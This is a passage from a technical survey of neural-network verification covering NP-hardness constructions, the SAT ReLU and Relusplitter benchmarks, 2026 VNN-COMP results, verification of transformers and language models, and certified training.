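| α,β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 131; 135 | 1,684; 1,763 | 31.0; 30.0 |

Marabou found 10% to 34% more proofs, while α,β-CROWN found one to four more on each set. On CNN-B-Adv, the average number of subproblems fell by 71% but the time fell by only 10%, which fits the argument that a GPU saves little time by skipping subproblems. Marabou found fewer counterexamples on the text queries, 575 instead of 596. Davis and Wu attribute this to the changed search order, which can delay a counterexample by chance.

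Their success counts make the case against long clauses less clear-cut. In Marabou, 93% to 96% of attempts to shorten a clause succeeded, even though PICID had already tried to keep the clauses short, so many rejections evidently do not depend on every choice in the clause. In α,β-CROWN, 16% to 47% of attempts succeeded. The counts do not show how many phases each clause lost. The SAT solver discarded about 1% of the subproblems it checked in Marabou and 2% to 7% in α,β-CROWN, but each might otherwise have grown into a whole subtree.

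Some of the improvement on the aircraft and digit networks probably came from tighter bounds, since combining the two ranges tightened several bounds for each neuron tested. On the text queries, it tightened only three bounds per hundred neurons, so the learned rules about phases are the more likely reason Marabou proved 24 more properties there.

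## Formulas encoded as networks, and networks made harder on purpose

Better bounds, learned clauses and graphics processors have sped up the search on trained networks. No method can be fast on every network unless P = NP, because a ReLU network can encode any Boolean formula, and verifying that network also decides whether the formula has a solution. Katz and colleagues gave this argument in the appendix to the Reluplex paper. Other researchers have since used the construction to generate test problems, and a program called Relusplitter makes existing networks harder to verify without changing what they compute.

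### Turning a formula into a network

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, meaning in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a program can quickly convert every other problem in NP into it. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, and P would equal NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists.

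3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a Boolean formula has a solution when every clause has three literals (variables or negated variables). It is a standard NP-complete problem.

To convert such a formula into a network, give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Small pieces of network, called gadgets, then do the logic:

- **Negation:** 1 − x
- **Clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃:** y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))
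- **Conjunction of m clauses:** y₁ + … + yₘ, which the query requires to equal m

The clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" has the literals x₁, 1 − x₂ and x₃:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum of literals | Output of the ReLU | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The ReLU caps y at 1 however many literals are true, so the sum reaches m only if every clause is true. Without it, the last row would count as 3 and could make up for two false clauses.

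### Keeping the inputs at 0 or 1

The input region is a box, so the inputs can also be fractions. If every input is 1/2, every literal is also 1/2, each clause sums to 1.5, and every y equals 1, so any formula would seem to have a solution.

Katz and colleagues therefore add another gadget for each input, with a very small number ε:

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

The query requires its output to lie between 0 and ε, which is supposed to keep x within ε of 0 or 1. It does not work. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, point out that the gadget accepts every x between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.01 and x = 0.5, for example, both terms are 0, so the output is in the permitted range. They replace it with:

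max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2

This is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. For example, it is −0.3 at x = 0.3 and −0.5 at x = 0.5. If the query requires it to be 0 for every input, only assignments of 0s and 1s remain, and the network has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution.

The other half of the proof, that the problem is in NP, also had a gap. Katz and colleagues argue that anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. This check is quick only if some counterexample has a reasonable number of digits, which they did not show. Sälzer and Lange close this gap, so the theorem still holds. They start from the phases. Once these are known, only a linear program remains, and a solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution with a reasonable number of digits.

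Their argument also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number stays below some fixed limit, verification takes only polynomial time, however many inputs and weights the network has. The same holds if only the number of unstable neurons is limited.

The NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) notes that the opposite problem, deciding whether the property holds, is coNP-complete. Unless NP equals coNP, which most researchers also doubt, some true properties have no short proof of any kind. To prove them, even a verifier that always chose the best split would need an enormous tree.

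### How special the hard networks are

Only severe restrictions on the architecture could avoid this hardness. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and constants take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for networks with four neurons per layer, using a deep network that simulates a computing machine step by step. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes the whole truth assignment in the base-4 digits of a single number, with 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16.

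Hard networks do not depend on exactly tuned weights, and a little random noise does not make them easy either, as Soltanalian (2026) shows in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. The proof uses formulas with m clauses in which either all the clauses can be true at once or at least a tenth are false under every assignment. Telling these two cases apart is still NP-hard. Soltanalian's network has four ReLUs per clause, and its largest output is one third of the number of clauses that can be true together. This output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of about 0.017m on either side.

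Soltanalian then adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight and constant. On average this moves the output by at most about 0.009m, so the answer almost never changes. Therefore, if a verifier were fast on average over the noise for every starting network, it would give a fast randomised method for 3-SAT, which few researchers believe exists.

All these theorems concern the worst case. They show that some networks are hard to verify, and Soltanalian says explicitly that the result does not imply that typical trained networks are hard. Training fits a network to data, and there is no reason to expect it to reproduce the gadgets of a difficult formula. Reluplex needed only a tiny fraction of the possible splits on the aircraft networks, so they were evidently far from the worst case.

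### SAT ReLU: formulas with known answers

Most verification queries have no known correct answer, which makes it hard to tell whether a verifier is right. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester used the 3-SAT construction to create queries with known answers. His SAT ReLU benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe in the 2026 competition report, consists of 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random formulas. Each formula has v variables, where v is between 2 and 100, and c clauses, where c is between v and 5v. Its network has one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons and two outputs. The first output must reach 1 if every clause is true, and the second must not exceed 0, which rules out fractional inputs.

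*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) details a closely related set of networks. Their gadget for fractional inputs is x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. To generate a satisfiable formula, the researchers choose a solution, then add random clauses that do not contradict it.

The triangle relaxation is little help with this gadget. The input of its ReLU, z = 2x − 1, lies between −1 and 1, so the upper side of the triangle is a ≤ (z + 1)/2, which simplifies to a ≤ x. The relaxation therefore allows a = x, which makes x − a equal 0 for every x. Setting all inputs to 1/2 satisfies every constraint, whatever the formula, so the reject test always fails at the root.

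Splitting on this neuron restores the missing information. In the inactive branch a is 0, so x must be 0. In the active branch x − a equals 1 − x, so x must be 1. Each split gives a variable a truth value, as the Decide step does in DPLL, a SAT procedure from the 1960s. If two literals of a clause are false, the linear program forces the third to be true, as UnitPropagate does. Unless the verifier also tightens bounds, the linear program can infer no more than DPLL does on these networks, because once propagation stops, setting all the remaining variables to 1/2 satisfies every remaining clause.

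Kaulen and colleagues report that three verifiers solved all 100 instances in 2025, while PyRAT proved only 9 of the 50 unsatisfiable ones. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright (from the University of Kent) solved all 100, and PyRAT proved 39 of the unsatisfiable ones. Some of PyRAT's improvement may come from hardware, since it ran without a graphics processor in 2025 and with one in 2026. The perfect scores are weak evidence about the worst case, because formulas with 100 variables are small by the standards of modern SAT solvers.

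Counterexamples were much easier to find than proofs. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, and NNV, from Vanderbilt University, both found all 50 counterexamples, but ACT proved only one instance unsatisfiable and NNV proved none. If the satisfiable formulas were built from a solution chosen in advance, their literals can also help guide the search toward it. Under that solution, each three-literal clause can have any of the seven patterns with at least one true literal, so on average four literals in seven agree with the solution.

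SuperSimple received credit for 31 proofs, which looks suspicious because it never splits. By the argument above, a sound verifier that relaxes each neuron separately and does not split cannot prove any of these instances, provided that each clause has three different variables. The organisers also penalised SuperSimple on 14 other instances. Rounding is a possible cause, because the relaxation's lower bound on the second output is exactly 0, and a computed value of 10⁻⁸ would look like a proof.

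### Relusplitter: the same function at a higher cost

Relusplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, starts from an existing network and property. It destabilises stable neurons to produce a network that computes the same function but has more unstable neurons.

An identity that Sälzer and Lange use for another purpose shows how such a rewriting can work. Any number t equals max(0, t) − max(0, −t), so two ReLUs can replace a linear neuron. Suppose that a neuron's input z lies between 2 and 6 over the whole region. The neuron is always active and outputs z, which can also be written as:

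z = 4 + max(0, z − 4) − max(0, 4 − z)

The next layer's constants can absorb the 4. The inputs to both new ReLUs range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable. At z = 4 they both output 0, but each triangle allows an output of up to 1, so the relaxation allows any value from 3 to 5 where the original neuron gave exactly 4. This error can pass through the later layers and make other neurons unstable.

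A single split at z = 4 settles both new neurons and removes the error. But if the verifier has to split this way for 30 rewritten neurons, there are up to a billion combinations where the original network had one. A verifier that recognised such mirrored pairs could merge them again before the search.

The competition's Relusplitter benchmark draws on aircraft networks and on classifiers for digits and colour photographs. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of the instances and PyRAT 35.0%. The 2026 set had 120 instances:

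| Verifier | Proofs (of 96) | Counterexamples (of 24) | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 96 | 24 | 100% |
| Vibecheck | 96 | 24 | 100% |
| NeuralSAT | 84 | 24 | 90.0% |
| ACT | 90 | 18 | 90.0% |
| PyRAT | 70 | 24 | 78.3% |
| Bright | 58 | 24 | 68.3% |
| NNV | 51 | 6 | 47.5% |
| SuperSimple | 28 | 24 | 43.3% |

The two years used different sets of instances, so the higher rates do not necessarily mean that the verifiers improved. The rates also do not measure how much the rewriting slows a verifier down, because the benchmark appears to mix original and rewritten networks, and it allows three times as long for the rewritten ones. Measuring the slowdown directly would require comparing the times for each original network and its rewritten version.

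### Unstable neurons and parameter counts

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In 2026, PyRAT proved 15 of 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and 39 of the 50 unsatisfiable SAT ReLU instances, whose networks have at most 700 hidden neurons. Some of the VGG-16 properties let only a single pixel change, which probably leaves most of the neurons stable. In a SAT ReLU network, every input can range from 0 to 1, and nearly every neuron is unstable.

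Counting unstable neurons works better, but it can still mislead. A SAT ReLU network with 100 variables and 500 clauses has about 600 of them. The 500 in the clause gadgets need no splits, because the query requires them to be inactive, so the search has at most 2¹⁰⁰ cases, not 2⁶⁰⁰. The count also changes with the input region, and it doesn't measure how loose each triangle relaxation is.

How hard a property is to prove therefore depends on both the function a network computes and how the network represents it. Relusplitter changes the representation to make verification harder, but developers can also make verification easier, for example by training the network to have fewer unstable neurons.

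## The 2026 competition: which networks get certified

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The networks in the 2026 round ranged from aircraft networks with five inputs to an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the best verifier solved every instance for both. It did much worse on some image networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters. These success rates depend heavily on how much of the input may change and on how each benchmark's proposers chose its instances.

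### Rules and ranking

An instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit, and related instances form a benchmark. The organisers run all verifiers on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Each team chooses either 64 virtual processor cores without a GPU or fewer cores with a GPU. In 2026, ten of the thirteen verifiers ran on 32 cores and a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. The rules allow six hours per benchmark, or 3.6 minutes per instance if there are 100 instances.

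A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark scores 100. The 18 instances for the image classifier VGG-16 therefore count as much in total as the 1,080 instances of SafeNLP, which concern small text classifiers.

The regular track consists of benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. In 2026 it had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. The table shows Ladner and colleagues' results for the top four verifiers and for SuperSimple, which finished ninth.

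| Verifier | Score | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances, but this average hides large differences. SafeNLP supplies almost a third of all instances, and its networks have only 128 ReLUs each. Of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN did not solve, 190 come from five benchmarks of image classifiers: 77 from vision transformers, 40 from CIFAR-100, 28 from fully connected networks, 23 from TinyImageNet, and 22 from a benchmark of networks trained to be certifiable.

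The α,β-CROWN team also proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 benchmarks, including CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers. This may have given it an advantage, since it knew these networks well. But all teams could choose their verifier's settings, so the results generally show what experts can achieve with their own programs.

### SuperSimple: bounds without splitting

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote SuperSimple, the program that never splits, as a baseline for the competition. It first runs a gradient-based attack, then uses two of α,β-CROWN's bounding methods, CROWN and α-CROWN. Kaulen wanted to show how well someone without special expertise or hardware can do, and which benchmarks have become so easy that they no longer distinguish the best verifiers.

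SuperSimple solved about half as many instances as α,β-CROWN in total, but this exaggerates the difference because SuperSimple appears in the results of only 16 of the 24 benchmarks. On those 16, α,β-CROWN found only slightly more counterexamples than SuperSimple (1,087 against 1,007) but almost three times as many proofs (1,607 against 544). Attacks alone therefore find most of the known counterexamples, and the more elaborate methods matter mainly for proofs.

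| Benchmark | Proofs by SuperSimple | Proofs by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 120 | 121 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 21 | 25 |
| SafeNLP | 161 | 418 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 |
| Networks for computer systems | 26 | 194 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet | 0 | 139 |

The malware classifiers have up to 1.5 million parameters and about 4,000 inputs, and nearly all of their proofs needed only one round of bounding. By contrast, SuperSimple proved nothing on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, partly because the proposers had removed the images that CROWN alone could certify.

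Hardware probably mattered too, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU. α,β-CROWN proved a few of the TinyImageNet instances in less than a second, which leaves little time for a search. SuperSimple may have failed on these because bounding such a large network on a CPU took too long. α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes and, on small networks, an integer-programming solver. Splitting, faster hardware and tighter bounds therefore all contributed to the 1,063 additional proofs. To isolate the effect of splitting, the organisers would have to run α,β-CROWN on the same machine with splitting switched off.

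### Vibecheck: a verifier written with a coding agent

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that a language model wrote the software from a person's instructions. Vibecheck finished 65 points behind α,β-CROWN, whose methods go back to 2018, and had the best or joint-best score on 15 of the 24 benchmarks. It trailed α,β-CROWN most on traffic-sign recognition, by 39 points.

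Most of Vibecheck's methods were already known. It combines bound propagation, adjustable slopes like those of α-CROWN, integer programming and two ways of representing sets of values. Its developers call its GPU branch-and-bound solver "maybe new". Vibecheck is therefore mainly evidence that a coding agent can quickly turn published methods into a competitive program.

Bak's group also entered nnenum, an older verifier, which finished eleventh with 489 points. Comparing the two scores overstates Vibecheck's advantage, because nnenum ran without a GPU, took part in about half as many benchmarks and lost points for wrong answers. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck, although they can usually detect a false proof only if another verifier finds a counterexample.

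### Solve rates by type of network

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six benchmarks. A ResNet is a convolutional network with shortcuts that skip layers. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are collections of small colour photographs, with 100 and 200 classes respectively.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Permitted change | Proofs; counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | wide ranges of distance, angle and speed | 139; 47 | 100% of 186 |
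| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | from one pixel to all pixels | 18; 0 | 100% of 18 |
| MetaRoom | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | tiny camera movements | 93; 6 | 99% of 100 |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | all pixels | 139; 38 | 88.5% of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | all pixels | 127; 33 | 80% of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | all pixels, by up to 1/255 | 123; 0 | 61.5% of 200 |

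The network with the most parameters has a perfect score, and the vision transformers, which have about two thousand times fewer parameters, have the lowest score. Two other benchmarks include very large networks. In one, the networks have up to 67 million parameters, most of them zero, and only two inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 32 instances and took less than 8 seconds on the largest networks. In the other, an image generator is combined with a second network that evaluates the image. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of 21 instances.

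### The certificate for 138 million parameters

VGG-16 classifies photographs of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which gives the 150,528 inputs. Some of its 18 properties allow only a single pixel to change, while others allow changes to more pixels, up to all of them. Ladner and colleagues do not state the radius for any of the properties, so readers cannot tell from the results whether the proofs cover visible changes.

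The run times suggest that most of these proofs involved little search. α,β-CROWN proved each of the first 15 properties in 9 to 26 seconds, and most took just over 9. Search would probably have made the times vary much more. Loading the network and bounding it once may account for nearly all of the run time.

Changing one pixel can affect at most 576 of the first layer's 3.2 million neurons. The layer applies 64 filters to windows of 3 by 3 pixels, and each pixel lies in at most nine windows, so the limit is 9 × 64 = 576. The effect spreads in later layers, but if it stays small, most neurons remain stable and need no split.

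α,β-CROWN certified a network with 138 million parameters. Fifteen of its 18 proofs were apparently easy, but the other three came close to the time limit, taking between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds each. The limit was 1,200 seconds if it was the same for all 18 properties. Vibecheck proved one of those last three properties, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved none.

An aerospace network in the extended track, which holds the less popular benchmarks, had even more inputs, about 1.2 million. Four verifiers solved all six of its instances by finding counterexamples, so the results show that attacks can work on a network with that many inputs, but not whether a verifier can prove a property of one.

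### Small radii and filtered images

In the MetaRoom benchmark, a camera moves or turns slightly, and the classifier must still recognise the object. The movements are as small as 0.01 millimetres and the turns as small as 0.00025 degrees, which shifts the view by about 0.013 millimetres at a distance of three metres. The 99% success rate applies to changes of roughly this size, which are far smaller than the movements of a working robot.

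The proofs cover somewhat more than the camera movement. As the camera moves, all pixels change together in a fixed pattern, but the benchmark gives each pixel value its own lower and upper limit. The resulting box also contains combinations of pixel values that no movement produces.

The traffic-sign benchmark shows how the radius can decide the answer. It uses three networks, three images per network and five radii from 1 to 15. No verifier proved any of the 45 instances. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, most of them within a few seconds. Of the nine instances it left undecided, eight are at every fifth position in the published list, which probably corresponds to the smallest radius. (These networks also round many of their values to plus or minus 1, so the usual bounds for ReLUs are not enough.)

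Success rates on the image benchmarks also depend on which images the proposers kept. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images that CROWN could certify and limited the share of images with known counterexamples, which make up about 18% of the CIFAR-100 instances. For the vision transformers, they removed images that a strong attack could break and images that a method similar to CROWN could easily certify, which left the difficult ones.

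The share of all CIFAR-100 test images that α,β-CROWN can certify could therefore be higher than 80%, because the filter removed easy proofs, or lower, because it also removed many images for which no proof exists. The 80% also includes counterexamples. α,β-CROWN certified 127 of the 200 images, or 63.5%.

### What one certificate covers

Each of these 127 proofs covers one photograph and one radius. Covering every possible 32-by-32 colour image with boxes of radius 1/255 would take more than 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ certificates. Nearly all of these images would be noise, but the ones that matter have no simple description, so a developer cannot ask for a proof over "all photographs of dogs".

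When a network has few inputs, a proof can cover everything the network may encounter. The networks in the Cersyve benchmark have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and serve as safety certificates for simple control systems with two to six state variables. In each instance, the verifier must determine whether the certificate is valid over the entire permitted range of states. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all 12 instances, six with proofs and six with counterexamples.

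Some benchmarks bring image networks closer to this situation by placing an image generator in front of them. In one, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The generator produces these images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two that represent variation in the surroundings. Nine verifiers solved all 60 instances. The proofs cover ranges of positions and headings, which are much more useful than ranges of pixel values, but they do not cover images that the generator cannot produce, such as those with unfamiliar shadows or rain.

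### Global robustness and other comparisons

Global robustness removes the dependence on a single input. Requiring the same label for all pairs of nearby inputs would be too strict, because any classifier that uses more than one label has a boundary somewhere, with nearly identical inputs on either side. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, therefore use a definition that limits how much an output can change. An output f is (ε, δ)-globally robust over an input region if every two inputs x and x′ in that region satisfy:

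‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε implies |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

Global robustness is a relational property, meaning it compares several runs of the network. A globally robust cruise-control network would never output very different accelerations for two similar traffic situations.

A verifier can check such a property by joining two copies of the network into one. If each copy has n unstable neurons, there are up to 4ⁿ combinations of phases. The input region is also much larger than for local robustness, so more neurons are unstable.

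Bounding the two copies separately also ignores how close their inputs are. For example, if a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1 in both copies, and the two inputs differ by at most 0.1, separate bounds still allow the ReLU to output 0 in one copy and 1 in the other. The true difference is at most 0.1, because a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does.

Verifiers for relational properties therefore also track the differences. Let d be the difference between a neuron's inputs in the two copies and e the difference between its outputs. If d lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, a linear relaxation is:

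l(u − d)/(u − l) ≤ e ≤ u(d − l)/(u − l)

With l = −0.1 and u = 0.1, this allows any e from −0.05 to 0.05 at d = 0, although equal inputs always give equal outputs. Fukuda and colleagues' verifier, SABRE, splits on the sign of d, which removes this error. In the branch where d is at least 0, the relaxation becomes 0 ≤ e ≤ d.

Some error remains, however, because d alone does not determine e. If d = 0.1, e is 0.1 when both copies of the neuron are active and 0 when both are inactive. Splitting on differences alone can therefore never make the relaxation exact, and Fukuda and colleagues state that SABRE is incomplete. On 817 problems about aircraft networks and image classifiers, SABRE solved more instances than methods that split individual neurons, and was faster.

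*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) approaches the same problem with zonotopes, which describe a set by a centre and a list of directions. Each point is the centre plus some multiple of each direction, with all multiples between −1 and 1. Two values that share multiples stay linked. For example, if p = 1 + 2s and q = 1 + 2s + 0.1t, where s and t lie between −1 and 1, then p ranges from −1 to 3 and q from −1.1 to 3.1, but q − p = 0.1t stays between −0.1 and 0.1.

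The competition also includes some relational properties. Several of its networks predict how many entries a database search will return, and a larger input should never give a smaller prediction. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 instances in the benchmark that contains these queries. The extended track had 50 monotonicity queries about the aircraft networks, and four verifiers found a counterexample to every one.

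### Transformers

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder to verify because they contain operations that no choice of phases makes linear. For each part of the input, a self-attention layer computes a weighted average of information from the other parts. The weights come from multiplying numbers that all depend on the input.

A small example shows why splitting helps less here than with a ReLU. Suppose that p and q both lie between −1 and 1, and the verifier needs a lower bound on pq. Since (1 + p)(1 + q) and (1 − p)(1 − q) cannot be negative, it can use two linear bounds:

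pq ≥ −p − q − 1 and pq ≥ p + q − 1

At p = q = 0 both bounds equal −1, while the true product is 0. If the verifier splits the range of p at 0, the bounds in the upper half become pq ≥ −p and pq ≥ p + q − 1, and the largest error falls to 0.5, at p = 0.5 and q = 0. Another split halves the error again. One split makes a ReLU exactly linear, but no finite number of splits removes the error for a product, so the argument that a search ends after at most 2ⁿ cases no longer applies.

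Better bounds on these products reduce the need for splitting. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose two kinds of linear bounds whose parameters the verifier can adjust.

The vision transformers in the competition are simplified. They have only two or three layers with three attention heads each, and their proposers replaced layer normalisation, a standard operation, with one that is easier to verify. They classify about 60% of the test images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 123 of the 200 images, Vibecheck for 111 and PyRAT for 70.

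ACT received credit for all 200, with published times of about one second each. This result needs independent confirmation. The proposers had removed the images with known counterexamples, so a program that answered UNSAT every time would have received the same score.

### Language models

The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, more than a thousand times as many as these vision transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a zonotope method to GPT-2. The method calculates how strongly each output depends on each input number near a given text, and adds a bound on the error of this linear approximation. If the result shows that the predicted next token (roughly, the next word) keeps a higher score than the alternatives, the method certifies the prediction for inputs near that text.

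For a small sentiment classifier with two outputs, the method needs two backward passes through the network. GPT-2 has 50,257 outputs, one for each token in its vocabulary, and computing the dependence for all of them is infeasible, so the method builds its zonotope for a limited number of outputs. The experiments used 50 text samples for each radius.

These certificates usually don't cover rewording. A language model turns each token into a vector, and the certificates cover only small changes to these vectors. Replacing one word with another usually changes the vector much more.

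Leading verifiers also usually give up completeness to scale to large networks, according to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses zonotopes to verify language models. The NeuralSAT team is also working on GPT-style networks, with a method called ZonoGPT.

Memory is another obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard bound propagation has to fit the weights and the coefficients of the bounds on a single GPU. GPT-2's weights take up about half a gigabyte. But for a text of 100 tokens, one of its wide layers has 307,200 neurons and the input has 76,800 numbers, so a table with one coefficient for each pair would take 94 gigabytes, about four times the memory of the GPU used in the competition. A verifier can calculate the table in parts, but this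 takes longer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin instead adapt α,β-CROWN's software to divide the data among several GPUs, as developers do when they train large models.

SafeNLP avoids these difficulties by verifying a small classifier that could act as a filter for a larger language system. One version detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other concerns medical safety. An existing language model, Sentence-BERT, first converts each sentence into a vector, and the benchmark uses 30 numbers per sentence. The proposers generated variants of each sentence with typing errors, replaced words and new phrasing, then took the smallest box containing all their vectors.

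α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all 1,080 instances, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Each proof covers every generated variant of a sentence, as well as any other sentence whose vector falls inside the box. A counterexample is harder to interpret, because it is a list of 30 numbers and there may be no sentence that produces it.

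## Classifiers trained to be certifiable

Developers can make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. Certified training builds a verifier's bounds into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Verifiers can issue far more robustness certificates for the resulting networks than for others, but these networks classify fewer images correctly.

### Interval bounds as a training loss

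Most certified training uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which is interval arithmetic applied layer by layer. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, set out the steps. In the first layer, changing every pixel by up to ε moves a neuron's sum by at most ε times the total of its absolute weights. Each later layer computes its bounds l and u from the previous layer's bounds l′ and u′:

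u = W⁺max(0, u′) + W⁻max(0, l′) + b

l = W⁺max(0, l′) + W⁻max(0, u′) + b

W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The last layer gives a lower bound on each margin, which is the correct label's score minus a rival label's score. Computing the bounds with these formulas takes about as long as running the network four times, and a rearranged version takes roughly half that time.

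Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, log(1 + Σe^(−m)), where the sum runs over the margins m. IBP training replaces the margins at the image with their lower bounds over the box. With one rival label, a lower bound of −2 gives a loss of 2.13, and a lower bound of 2 gives 0.13. The loss rises as margins fall, so the IBP loss is never smaller than the worst loss in the box. If every lower bound is positive, the image is certified without search.

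At the start of training, the intervals can be too wide to be useful. CNN-7, the standard network in this field, has five convolutional and two fully connected layers. Each neuron in its second layer computes a weighted sum of 576 inputs. If the weights have an average size of 0.05, the neuron's interval is about 29 times as wide as those of its inputs, and later layers multiply the width further. Researchers therefore start with small weights and raise the radius gradually from 0, often across 80 passes through the training data.

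### Stable neurons and smaller triangles

Training can narrow the intervals by shrinking the weights or by making neurons inactive over the whole box. An inactive neuron always outputs 0, so it adds no width to the next layer.

Both changes help a verifier. A narrower interval is less likely to contain 0, so there are fewer unstable neurons to split. The remaining triangles also shrink, since halving both bounds of a neuron halves its largest overshoot. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tunes a certified training method partly by the share of unstable neurons.

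However, small weights and inactive neurons also limit what the network can compute. A network whose scores can change only slightly near every training image has more trouble separating similar images of different classes.

IBP gives looser bounds than methods such as CROWN but tends to train better networks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to a smoother loss, which is easier to minimise.

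### The cost in accuracy

The usual alternative is adversarial training, which attacks the network at every training step and trains it on the altered images the attack finds. De Palma compared the two approaches on CNN-7 networks. "Accuracy" in the table is the share of unaltered test images the network classifies correctly.

| Images and radius | Training | Accuracy | Correct under attack | Certified |
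|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | adversarial | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| | certified | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| | certified | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | adversarial | 47.2% | 34.2% | 17.4% |
| | certified | 43.8% | 32.3% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | adversarial | 40.3% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| | certified | 28.2% | 17.9% | 5.6% |

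The last column covers only the first 500 test images, so the certified share on TinyImageNet can exceed the share that withstood attacks.

A certified share of 0.0% means that the verifier completed no proofs within its limit of ten minutes per image, not that the network is fragile. The adversarially trained networks withstood more attacks in every row, so they may well be more robust, even though the verifier could not prove it.

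De Palma also used distillation to train the certified networks in the table, penalising differences between their last hidden layers and those of the adversarially trained networks. Averaged over six runs at radius 2/255, this raised accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255 it raised accuracy by about one point and left certified accuracy essentially unchanged.

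### MTL-IBP: two losses and one coefficient

MTL-IBP combines the two kinds of training through a coefficient α between 0 and 1:

loss = (1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × interval loss

MTL stands for multi-task learning. The true worst loss in the box is at least the adversarial loss, because the attack may miss the worst input, and at most the interval loss. If the adversarial loss is 0.3 and the interval loss is 20, the combined loss is 0.38 with an α of 0.004 and 10.15 with an α of 0.5.

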